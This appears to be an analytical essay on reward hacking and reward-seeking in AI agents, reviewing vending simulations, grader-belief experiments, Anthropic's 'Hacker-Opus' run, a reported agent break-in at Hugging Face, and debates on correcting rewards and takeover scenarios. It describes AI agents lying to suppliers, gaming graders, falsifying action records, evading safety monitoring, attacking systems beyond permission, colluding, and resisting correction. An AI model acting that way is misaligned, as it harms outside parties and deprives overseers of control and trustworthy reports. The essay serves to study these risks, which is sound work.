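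TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke agreements with competitors, invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. It links this conduct to a record average balance of $11,182, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also presents that figure as a result of the competition. But TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, attributes the figure to five runs in which Opus 5 had no competitors, so the record is not evidence that breaking agreements increases profits. TechFeed reports that Sol won the competition with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

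Broken agreements are also a poor measure of harm. Price fixing is illegal in most countries, and a seller who breaks a price-fixing agreement usually helps customers. When Sol broke its agreement with competitors, each buyer saved a cent. Inventing a bid or withholding a refund directly harms the other party, so it is better evidence of how an agent would treat people outside the simulation.

Earlier models varied widely in how honest they were. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the deception that the company had seen in several previous Claude models, though Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels and earned much less than its predecessors. The deception returned in Fable 5, the next model the company reported on. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how the model told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that did not exist, and formed cartels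 in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. The models differ in too many other ways to establish that honesty reduces earnings in this test.

Anthropic describes Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date, based on the company's automated behaviour audit. The audit and the vending test can both be accurate, because a model may behave well in most situations but badly when its instructions mention only money. The models may also have recognised that the business was simulated and treated deception as part of the game. Either way, the test can't show how their behaviour would change if developers trained them for months with the balance as the reward.

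### Is it reward hacking if the owner gets the profit?

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that doesn't serve the intended outcome, so whether exploiting an incomplete measure counts as reward hacking depends on what the people who set the goal want. Suppose the owner of a vending business wants only money. If her agent invents a rival bid to get a discount, she gets what she wants and the supplier bears the cost. On this view, the reward worked, and the fault lies in the owner's goal. El and Zou point out that the public usually bears such costs unless a court holds the company liable, which economists describe as a market failure. A more accurate measure of profit would only help the agent earn more at other people's expense.

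Most owners would probably say they want honest, lawful profit, even if they only typed "maximise the balance". In that case the invented bid is reward hacking, specifically gaming, because the balance is correct and the agent exploited what it leaves out. One way to find out what an owner wants is to ask whether she would object to the lie if she were sure nobody else would discover it. If she objects only to getting caught, her intended outcome is profit minus expected fines.

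The shop owner's intentions may not be the only ones that count. The company that developed the model also shapes its goals, and it may want the model to be honest with suppliers whatever the owner prefers. A lie to a supplier can then serve the owner's intended outcome but violate the developer's intentions.

The choice of definition affects who can be expected to fix the problem. Cursor repaired Composer's broken tool calls because they made its product worse. An owner who profits from a cartel has no comparable reason to change the reward, and customers who don't know about the cartel can't complain about it. The argument that live users turn every attempted hack into a bug report therefore fails when owner and agent both gain. Someone else, such as a regulator or a court, has to make the harm costly to the owner through fines or damages.

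The definition of reward hacking also affects what researchers count. If agents form a profitable cartel in every run, a study that looks only for losses to the owner would record no reward hacking, while one that includes the customers' interests would record it every time. The term is clearer when it covers only cases where the agent fails to produce what the goal-setters intended, because an owner who wants a cartel needs a different remedy from one who got a cartel by accident. Under that definition, however, a low rate of reward hacking is no evidence that an agent is harmless to everyone else.

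## Do agents trained on a measure come to pursue the measure itself?

Telling an agent to maximise a bank balance gives it a goal in words, whereas training it on profit only makes actions more probable if they came before a high profit figure. The agent might learn a collection of habits that happen to raise profit. It might also learn that there is a figure to raise, and start looking for ways to raise it.

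An agent is reward-seeking if it chooses actions because it expects a reward for them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, treats reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. This degree can vary with the setting. For example, a model may take the grader into account when it writes code but not when it chats. A model may also seek reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining, and the study counts both as reward-seeking.

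### Learned exploits and reward-seeking

Suppose a fitness agent's users wear a tracker that counts bus journeys as steps. The developers then switch to a tracker that ignores bus journeys but keeps its log in a file that the agent can edit. The agent never had such access during training. What it does next depends on what it learned:

| What the agent learned | With the old tracker | With the new tracker |
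|---|---|---|
| A habit of recommending bus journeys | Recommends bus journeys | Still recommends them, although they no longer pay |
| An aim of getting users to walk | Recommends walks | Recommends walks |
| An aim of raising its reward | Recommends bus journeys | Looks for another way, and may edit the log |

Developers who watched the agent with the old tracker could not tell whether it was acting out of habit or trying to raise its reward. Replacing the tracker addresses the habit, which further training should gradually remove, but not reward-seeking. Only a reward-seeking agent would be expected to tamper with a log if it had never done anything similar in training.

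EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tests whether models that learn to cheat with some exploits will also use new ones. The researchers built a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier, then fine-tuned models on some of the exploits and tested them on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models became significantly more likely to use the unfamiliar exploits, whether or not they were asked to cheat. Qwen models showed a significant increase only when explicitly asked to cheat. So some models learn more than the particular tricks they practised, but a general habit of probing test code would produce the same result without any desire for reward.

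### When the learned goal differs from the reward

An agent can also acquire a goal that is neither the intended outcome nor the reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In a well-known example cited by Højmark and colleagues, an agent had to collect a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead, because running right had always led to the coin in training. The reward was correct, but the agent could earn it during training by pursuing either goal.

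A fitness agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its reward is the fall in users' resting heart rate, and all its users during training improved by running. The agent might learn to aim for getting people to run. It would then urge a user with a damaged knee to run, and she would stop exercising altogether. This is not reward hacking, because her fitness and the agent's reward would both suffer.

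The usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to add training cases in which the intended goal and the learned one call for different behaviour, such as levels with the coin on the left or users who cannot run. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work against reward-seeking. An agent that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will also earn high rewards in the new cases, so training will not penalise it.

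### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

Many early arguments about AI risk assumed that an agent trained on reward would end up wanting reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputed this, predicting that agents built from neural networks would not come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". He described reward as a tool that shapes the agent's thinking, and argued against reading a reward function as a ranking of outcomes that the agent adopts.

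The argument is easiest to follow in the simplest kind of policy training, where each update is roughly

change in weights = step size × reward × (direction that makes the action more probable)

The reward only determines the size of the change to the network. It need not be among the network's inputs, so the agent may never observe it. In Turner's example of an agent rewarded for picking up trash, the update strengthens whatever computations led the agent to recognise the trash, approach it and put it away. Nothing in the update formula adds a desire for the reward itself. If the agent never tampers with its reward during training, no update strengthens tampering, and an agent that has come to care about tidy rooms has no reason to fake a tidy room.

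Turner's argument is a good reply to anyone who infers the agent's goal directly from the training algorithm. It is less convincing as a prediction about capable agents, because the update strengthens every computation that contributed to the rewarded action, including any helpful thoughts about what the grader would accept. Whether the prediction holds therefore depends on how often such thoughts occur and how much they help.

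One commenter in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's essay, raises another objection, arguing that the thesis fails even for this simple kind of training because of meta-learning, in which an agent learns how to learn. After training on many different tasks, a network with fixed weights may be able to try something in a new task, observe the reward and adjust its behaviour. This inner learning procedure can be directed at reward even if the outer training algorithm is not. One example would be Cohen's agent that works out the rules of unfamiliar video games.

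Like Cohen's argument, the objection to Turner's argument applies only if the agent can observe its reward or something close to it. A fitness agent that reads the step log every morning meets this condition, so Turner's argument is less reassuring about agents rewarded by real-world outcomes.

### Which motives training favours

If a way of thinking tends to produce high rewards, training makes it more common, whatever the motive behind it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motives that could do about equally well. Fitness-seekers want reward or something closely tied to it, such as being the model that the developers deploy. Schemers earn reward because deployment would let them achieve some other goal. Agents in the third family have many narrower motives, such as liking tidy code and disliking failed tests, which together produce well-rewarded behaviour.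 Since all of these agents would score well, developers cannot tell from the scores which family they have produced.

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, uses a simple mathematical model to ask when reward-seeking would win. Let p be the chance that the agent reasons about how to earn reward on a given attempt. Let S be its average reward when it does, and L its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. Then

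expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

If seeking reward directly earns an agent more reward than using specific skills, training makes the agent more likely to seek reward. But training also improves the specific skills, and reward-seeking loses its advantage once those skills earn as much. Whether the agent ends up mainly seeking reward depends on which grows faster, its tendency to seek reward or its specific skills.

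A simplified numerical example shows why the variety of tasks matters. Suppose S stays at 0.5, L starts at 0.2, p starts at 0.1 percent, and training adjusts the log-odds of p and L in proportion to how much each adjustment would raise the expected reward. With a single task, p has risen only to about 0.1001 percent by the time L reaches 0.5. Now suppose the agent trains on many tasks, and reward-seeking carries over fully between them while the specific skills don't carry over at all. Every task then raises p, while each specific skill improves only through its own task. With about 900 tasks, reward-seeking takes over before the specific skills catch up. If p starts at 1 percent, about 100 tasks are enough.

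These thresholds are not forecasts. The essay acknowledges that its assumptions are strong and unrealistic, and that researchers would first need to test them in small language models. It assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that the two kinds of skill develop independently. In practice, an agent that realises the grader rewards a correct proof must still be able to write one. Readers of the essay also note that other abilities, such as arithmetic, transfer widely without being reward-seeking.

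The assumption about transfer is still plausible for the agents that Silver and Sutton propose. These agents would receive a different mixture of signals for each user's goal, so the ability to work out what currently earns reward would be useful for all of them. Their long streams of experience could also give them more opportunity to seize control of how their reward is produced. Redwood Research argues that an agent concerned only with reward in the current episode has little opportunity to do this if the episode is one short task. An agent that treats months of deployment as a single episode has far more time.

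### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers cannot identify a reward-seeking model from behavior that the grader rewards and the developers also want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed by training them on documents written for the purpose. They trained one copy of a model on documents stating that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents stating the opposite. Both copies then faced programming tasks in which they could keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to complete the task.

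The researchers used saved copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from an early and a late stage of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The models broke their promise in the following shares of about 300 runs per condition:

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
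| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both sets of documents discuss honesty, so a general reminder to be honest cannot explain the difference. The late copy sided with the grader over the leadership, regardless of which one preferred honesty. The 87 percent rate was also close to its rate before it read any documents, which would make sense if it already assumed that completing the task was what earned reward.

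Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader during training, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than others. When neither authority was the grader, the model's preferences changed much less. The researchers also examined versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat. Beliefs about what the grader preferred shifted the behaviour of these versions by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

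They taught the beliefs through training because a model may recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. In one trial, a model wrote that it would follow the users' preference because that was what graders would reward. Reading a model's reasoning can also miss reward-seeking. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 copies mentioned graders in 30 to 32 percent of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

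The results weaken Turner's prediction but don't refute it. They show that reinforcement learning can make a language model much more responsive to what it believes a grader rewards, but the model may not value reward above everything else. It might treat the grader's preferences as the best guide to what counts as finishing the job. The models also had no safety training, which could change the results.

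### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

If cheating can spread from one exploit to another, it might also spread to tampering or to actions that earn no reward at all. In an early experiment that Anthropic described in 2024, Denison and colleagues tested whether language models that had learned to game easy tasks would go on to tamper with their own reward. Some did, though rarely, without any training on tampering. The experiment showed that this progression was possible, but its tasks were artificial and its models are now several generations old.

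Anthropic used more realistic training in a study published in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its reward and then trained it in real programming environments. After it learned to cheat, it also began to deceive people and sabotage work. IBTimes UK reports in the headline of *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* that the model hid dangerous intent 70 percent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of, because 70 percent of all answers would be much more alarming than 70 percent of answers that were already harmful.

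Strict warnings during training not to cheat made sabotage and lying more likely, The Decoder reports. When the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable, blatant misbehaviour almost disappeared, according to IBTimes UK. This is probably because a model rewarded for cheating despite a ban learns to defy the people it works for, even though each exploit earns the same reward either way.

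Much of this wider misbehaviour does not look like reward-seeking. Sabotage can lower a model's score, and a model that pursued only reward would avoid it in those cases. The model may instead have learned to act like an agent that breaks rules. Training on a flawed measure can therefore produce at least two problems, pursuit of the measure and a broader disregard for instructions, and evidence of one is not necessarily evidence of the other.

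Other researchers have not always found the same spread. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that two models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, learned to cheat without becoming severely misaligned. The researchers trained both models on various altered coding tasks and custom exploits, which they consider almost certainly less realistic than Anthropic's.

The documents a model is trained on may partly explain its behaviour. In work they describe as preliminary, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents describing Claude's supposed tendency to cheat, without demonstrating how, could raise or lower the amount of cheating. Tests that find no misbehaviour are also inconclusive, because it may appear only in certain circumstances. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies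 can hide misbehaviour by confining it to such circumstances.

### Anthropic's deliberately exploitable training run

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and Hubinger reported a larger experiment in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew to be exploitable. They wanted to approximate a training run whose developers had made little effort to prevent cheating. They call the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

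Hacker-Opus learned to cheat on its tasks and then went much further in tests. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, it left the area it had permission to work in and attacked other organisations' systems to get the answers. It was willing to change how its reward was computed, offered advice on biological weapons to please a grader, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat. Its written reasoning during these actions showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score highly.

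When a test had no clear grader and no harmful route to a high score, Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current episode. This pattern fits reward-seeking better than a general tendency to break rules. It also makes the model's misbehaviour hard to detect, because ordinary behavioural tests often have neither a clear grader nor a harmful route to a high score.

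The model from which Hacker-Opus started never carried out unauthorised attacks in these exercises. The additional training is therefore the obvious cause, but the comparison can't show whether the exploitable tasks or simply more reinforcement learning produced the attacks. Training a third copy for just as long on repaired versions of the 80 environments would help separate the two. The exercises were also simulations, and Hacker-Opus may have attacked only because it recognised this. That is probably not the full explanation, because in some exercises it attacked after describing its target as real, though a statement in a model's reasoning doesn't prove what drives its behaviour.

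### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to exploit software vulnerabilities, some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The 700 were a small share of the agents OpenAI had launched, which numbered at least in the tens of thousands, but over 90 percent of those already in contact before the attack began took part.

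METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked, more than to steal answers. It used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
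| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 percent were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The agents that made them were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR often found their judgement unreliable.

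The agents were interested in the scorer because they believed it would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. Many of them had received impossible tasks, and they had found another way to produce the right answers. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way. The agents attacked a company partly to get past the check they expected, but according to METR, OpenAI was not running one.

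The incident resembles reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it in that the agents' behaviour depended on what they believed about a grader. They were also not repeating a familiar exploit. At least 20 percent showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and in the cases METR saw, their stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but went ahead. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

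A reader of Planned Obsolescence, a blog where one of the investigators discussed the incident, suggests instead that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task, and that influencing the evaluator was useful for that. The instructions said the agents would fail if they used any other route, so passing the scorer was part of the task as they understood it. This explains why they thought about the scorer, but it explains less well why agents that believed their task was impossible wanted to fake a solution, which might satisfy the scorer but would not complete the task.

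Their loyalty to one another is harder to reconcile with reward-seeking. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. An agent that wanted only its own reward should have refused. Some of these agents thought the scorer would reject them anyway, so they had little to lose. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others described their help as altruistic. An OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the help without reward-seeking.

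The inference is also limited because the agents were taking a test, and nothing indicates that their scores would have been used to train them. They may have kept an interest in graders from training, or they may not have known that they were being tested rather than trained. METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. Anthropic's experiment provides indirect evidence, since Hacker-Opus attacked its targets in a simulation based on this incident, while the model it started from never did. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that cheating in training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents, but they studied a different company's model, so their result does not establish what caused this one.

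Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for the cybersecurity incidents involving its own models. It found that biased reasoning had become less common across successive models, which it attributes to changes in their training. Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its audits before release. It has since added tests designed to provoke such misbehaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

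## Can people correct the reward while the agent is learning?

Developers who find that an agent has learned to exploit its reward can change the reward and retrain the agent. Silver and Sutton want to make these corrections part of training, with users adjusting the reward while the agent learns. Byrnes expects such corrections to work for quite a while, then fail once an agent can plan ways around the people who make them.

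### A reward that changes with feedback

The plan in Silver and Sutton's preprint has five steps:

1. The user states a goal in ordinary words, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network, the reward network, takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs the reward. It can select the signals that suit the goal, such as heart rate, sleep and steps.
3. The agent learns to increase this reward.
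4. From time to time, the user reports how satisfied she is, and training adjusts the reward network accordingly.
5. The agent goes on learning with the adjusted reward.

Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. If φ stands for the settings of the reward network, the two levels are

lower level: find the policy π(φ) that earns the most reward under φ

upper level: find the φ whose policy π(φ) satisfies the user most

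The agent might receive thousands of sensor readings for every rating, so Silver and Sutton expect a little human data to guide a lot of learning.

Suppose the reward network can choose among three weightings, and the agent has fully adapted to each:

| Main weight on | What the agent does | Gain in fitness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Gets her to pace the kitchen at midnight | Small | 4 out of 10 |
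| Steps and sleep | Suggests evening walks and earlier nights | Large | 7 out of 10 |
| Daily targets met | Sets easy targets and congratulates her | None | 9 out of 10 |

The user's feedback repairs the reward if only the first two weightings are available. For example, when she says she is tired, the network gives more weight to sleep. If the third weighting is also available, the same feedback leads the network to easy targets. The upper level maximises her satisfaction, so it corrects only the faults that she notices and dislikes.

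### The case for trial and error

Silver and Sutton claim that people can often correct a misaligned reward step by step. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up the Earth's resources making them. Under their plan, signs of human concern would change the reward long before that point. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits them. They add that, as with human goals, nothing guarantees perfect alignment. On a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that he did not claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research.

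Existing products provide some evidence that people can correct the reward while an agent is learning. Cursor fixed both of the exploits Composer found, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days. But in both cases staff diagnosed the fault and decided what to change. A reward network that learned from satisfaction ratings would have to do this by itself, and user ratings had probably made OpenAI's model more flattering.

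Silver and Sutton also suggest that physical delays may limit the pace of AI self-improvement. A new drug, for example, needs trials that take time, however quickly an AI designs it. But the same delays slow down corrections. Suppose a fitness agent with 100,000 users gives advice that injures one user in 1,000 each week. It will have injured 100 people if the developers notice after a week, but about 2,600 if the injuries take half a year to show. Physical delays also don't slow agents that work in software, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

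The preprint acknowledges that moving away from human data may make AI systems harder to interpret. Developers would then have to rely more on an agent's visible behavior, so faults that don't show in that behavior would be a bigger problem for the plan.

### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes writes that developers today train an agent and watch it, and if they don't like what it does, they switch it off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. He thinks this is a good approach for now, but that it stops working when an agent can plan well enough to get around the developers' intervention. An agent that expects a correction might hide its intentions or copy itself to another computer. Developers might see warning signs first, such as clumsy attempts at deception, but Byrnes fears that they would train these away and believe they had solved the problem.

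An agent might resist correction because it judges the change by its present values. People do the same when they refuse a drug they know they would enjoy because they don't want to become addicts. Suppose a fitness agent has come to value steps for their own sake. It expects 10,000 steps a day if the reward stays as it is, and 7,000 if the user changes the reward to give more weight to sleep. By its present values, the correction makes things worse. An agent that cares only about its future reward, whatever the formula, would not have this reason to resist if the new reward were as easy to earn. Whether an agent resists therefore depends on what training has taught it to value.

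Some corrections would also come too late. The agents Byrnes has in mind judge a plan in advance with a learned value function, which estimates how much reward the plan will bring. The actual reward corrects this estimate only after the agent has acted. That is soon enough to correct bad exercise advice, but too late if the agent has already copied itself or rewritten its reward code.

Byrnes's main objection to the two-level plan is that choosing among rewards doesn't help if all of them are unsafe. He imagines a reward network that sets the weights on 100 signals, including body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes. If a powerful agent would behave dangerously under every setting of the weights, even the best selection method would pick a dangerous one. He calls the options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He thinks adding the user's happiness or distress as a signal wouldn't help,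 because the agent could force people to produce the right signals, or alter them so that they do.

The logic is sound, but the premise is less certain. Byrnes supports it with examples and invites others to propose a reward he can't break, but this does not prove that every reward is unsafe. He thinks a safe one probably exists, since some people are both very capable and kind, though he says nobody knows how to write it. Whether the premise holds also depends on how powerful the agent is. A reward for steps and sleep could do a lot of good in an agent that can only send messages, even if it would be dangerous in one that could imprison the user.

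A commenter on the essay suggests that AI researchers would also object that early training would teach the agent not to coerce people, because it would be too weak to succeed and would get negative feedback for trying. Byrnes replies that good learners revisit early lessons. AlphaZero learned that losing the queen is bad, but it also learned when to sacrifice it. However, AlphaZero could try sacrifices in millions of games at no risk, while an agent that tries to coerce a live user risks being shut down.

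In December 2025 Byrnes returned to the subject in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He points out that penalising an agent for lying is the same as penalising it for getting caught, because the reward function can respond only to lies that somebody detects. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.5, an undetected lie earns 1 and a detected lie earns −1. If d is the chance of detection, a lie earns on average

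(1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d

so lying pays when d is below 25 percent. If the penalty rises to −10, lying pays only when d is below about 4.5 percent. A harsher penalty therefore removes more lies, but an agent that can tell which lies are safe still profits from those.

Byrnes directs this argument at agents that get all or nearly all of their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He thinks today's chatbots mostly inherit their kindness from human writing, so their good behaviour is some evidence of good motives. The argument therefore applies more directly to Ineffable Intelligence, which intends to train without human data, than to Cursor's programming assistant.

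### What Sutton and Silver have said since

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. In his December essay, Byrnes still calls the preprint's treatment of rewards cursory and flawed.

Sutton has also questioned whether people should always keep control. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports that Sutton argued at a 2023 event that granting advanced agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary. In a later talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether the threat was a property of AI systems or something people project onto machines that don't exist yet. Byrnes replies that the preprint itself contains detailed reasoning about such machines.

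In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton firmly rejected the idea that people would become irrelevant if his company succeeded. He also said that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and has to keep changing. He was talking about knowledge, but this is also a reasonable argument for keeping the reward adjustable.

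Javed, his cofounder, criticised Cursor's practice of pooling data from many users. He would like to teach his own copy of a model without competing with 100,000 other people over what it learns. That could make an agent more responsive to its user, but harder for a company to check. Cursor can test each new version on benchmarks before releasing it. If 100,000 users each had an agent that learned separately, Cursor would have no common version to test, and only one person might see a given fault.

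In an April 2026 WIRED interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver suggested watching agents in simulations to see how they behave towards others, including less intelligent ones. This could expose many faults before they harm anyone. But Sutton told Sequoia Capital that any simulation is microscopic compared with the world, and that nobody can generate synthetic data about what goes on in other people's minds. If he is right, a simulation would be least reliable at representing the user's satisfaction, on which correcting the reward depends. An agent might also recognise the simulation and behave differently.

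David Silver wants to build a superintelligence that never stops learning, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, so people might have to keep correcting its reward indefinitely. His research since the preprint includes a 2025 paper in *Nature*, led by Junhyuk Oh, in which a computer discovered a reinforcement learning algorithm that outperformed human-designed ones on Atari games. That paper is about how agents learn from a reward, not how people choose one.

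### Which mistakes people can still repair

Both sides are right about some mistakes. Trial and error needs a person to notice the mistake and enough time to undo its effects:

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | A programming agent asks needless questions | A fitness agent's advice ruins a user's knee |
| **Hidden** | A tracker counts bus journeys as steps | A diet raises the risk of heart disease ten years later |

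Silver and Sutton's plan works for the needless questions, because users complain and the next version can behave differently. Correcting the reward after the ruined knee protects other users but not the injured one. The tracker error can last for years, but it does limited harm, and an audit with a second device would expose it. Trial and error alone can't prevent the heart disease, because the damage is the first sign of the mistake.

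Byrnes argues that a capable future agent would hide its mistakes and make them irreversible, since people could otherwise correct them. The attack on Hugging Face partially supports this, because some of the agents aimed to falsify the record of their actions. But they seem to have been trying to fool an automated scorer, and people did discover the attack.

While an agent is learning, developers can decide which actions it may take without approval. A fitness agent might be free to change the time of a reminder but need a doctor's approval to recommend a fast. This keeps many mistakes reversible, but it gives the agent less autonomy than Silver and Sutton want.

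### When the agent changes what the user wants

A correction from the user is only as good as the preferences behind it, and an agent that talks to her every day can change those. In 2024 Micah Carroll, who also worked on the experiments with simulated users, and colleagues analysed this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the user has a cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences and can change in response to the agent's actions. Her judgement of what the agent does at time t is

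R(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

where sₜ is the state of the world and aₜ is the action. The designers have to decide which θ to use.

Suppose a user wants to train for hill walks. The agent can help her do that, or it can persuade her that keeping up a streak in the app matters more:

| What the agent does | Score by her original preferences | Score by her later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Helps her train for hill walks | 6 | 6 |
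| Persuades her to care about streaks | 2 | 9 |

The agent will persuade her if it maximises either her approval at each moment, as Silver and Sutton's upper level seems to require, or the approval of the person she finally becomes. Using her original preferences seems safer, because they favour the hill walks.

Now suppose another user dislikes exercise. Coaxing her into swimming, which she comes to love, scores 2 by her original preferences and 9 by her later ones. Leaving her alone scores 6 by either. Many people would welcome this change, but an agent that follows her original preferences would never coax her into swimming. Because the scores are the same as in the previous example, no rule that uses only these scores can allow the swimming and forbid the streaks.

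Designers could instead use the preferences she would have developed without the agent, but they would have to estimate these, and she might never have discovered swimming. They could also let the agent act only when all the relevant preferences agree that acting is better than doing nothing, but that rules out both the streaks and the swimming. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. They argue from simplified examples, so their work does not show how often the problem would arise in a real product.

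A user could say in advance which changes to her preferences she would welcome, such as learning to enjoy exercise. This would help her agent distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, provided that it had not already influenced her answer.

### Scenarios in which only hidden exploits survive

*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, published in 2021 by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes what might happen if developers kept patching their measures. In the story, automated systems run much of the economy, and people find cases in which a system has produced good figures by bad means. They respond with more sensors, longer evaluations and automated investigators, and the visible problems decline. Eventually the systems control what the sensors show, and the records still look good after people have lost control. The story is not evidence that this will happen, and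 Christiano wrote that he had made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected.

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, imagined a company that trains a model called Alex on human ratings of many kinds of work. Alex comes to understand its raters well. The raters penalise any deception they discover, which could teach Alex either to be honest or to deceive only when nobody will notice. Both would earn high ratings. Cotra argued that such training would probably lead to an AI takeover if the company took no specific countermeasures.

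A small calculation shows the mechanism behind both scenarios. Suppose an agent has 90 obvious exploits, each with a 90 percent chance of discovery in any month, and 10 subtle ones, each with a 5 percent chance. Developers permanently remove every exploit they discover. In the first month, they find about 81. After a year, practically all the obvious exploits are gone, but about 5 of the subtle ones remain. Because the developers now find a new exploit only about every four months, they might conclude that they have nearly finished.

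The patches have removed about 95 percent of the exploits, which is a large improvement unless the remaining ones are much more harmful. This result depends on the developers' methods staying the same. If better audits raised the monthly chance of finding a subtle exploit to 30 percent, only about 0.14 subtle exploits would remain on average after a year. But in the scenarios, the systems also get better at hiding their exploits. A similar change occurred on a small scale in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, where filtering the training data pushed the model towards a subtler form of manipulation.

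### Does reward hacking hold agents back?

A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues more optimistically that reward hacking makes agents less useful, so developers will have to solve much of it to make progress. AlphaZero became superhuman in games where it could not hack the reward, but in most valuable work an agent could. The commenter imagines a million AI researchers that produce convincing papers and code that doesn't work. AI progress would then stall until people found a better way to specify rewards, and the same solution might help make AI safe.

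Byrnes answers that developers could get useful work out of agents much more simply, by giving a person a reward button and telling her to press it only when she is sure she won't regret it. If she asks an agent to earn $1 billion, she can check her bank account, wait, and investigate where the money came from. If she later changes her mind, an undo function could reverse the reward's changes to the agent's weights. She doesn't need to understand the agent's methods, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The method would work only until the agent could seize the button. It also requires agents that can learn from rare rewards, an ability Byrnes expects any very capable AI to have.

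The commenter objects that waiting for people to grade the work is slow and expensive. With a 90-day wait, a single project would produce about four rewards a year, though 1,000 projects running in parallel would produce about 4,000. The check would also miss exploits discovered after the wait ends. A fraud that comes to light after a year would pass a 90-day check, and the undo function would not return the victims' money.

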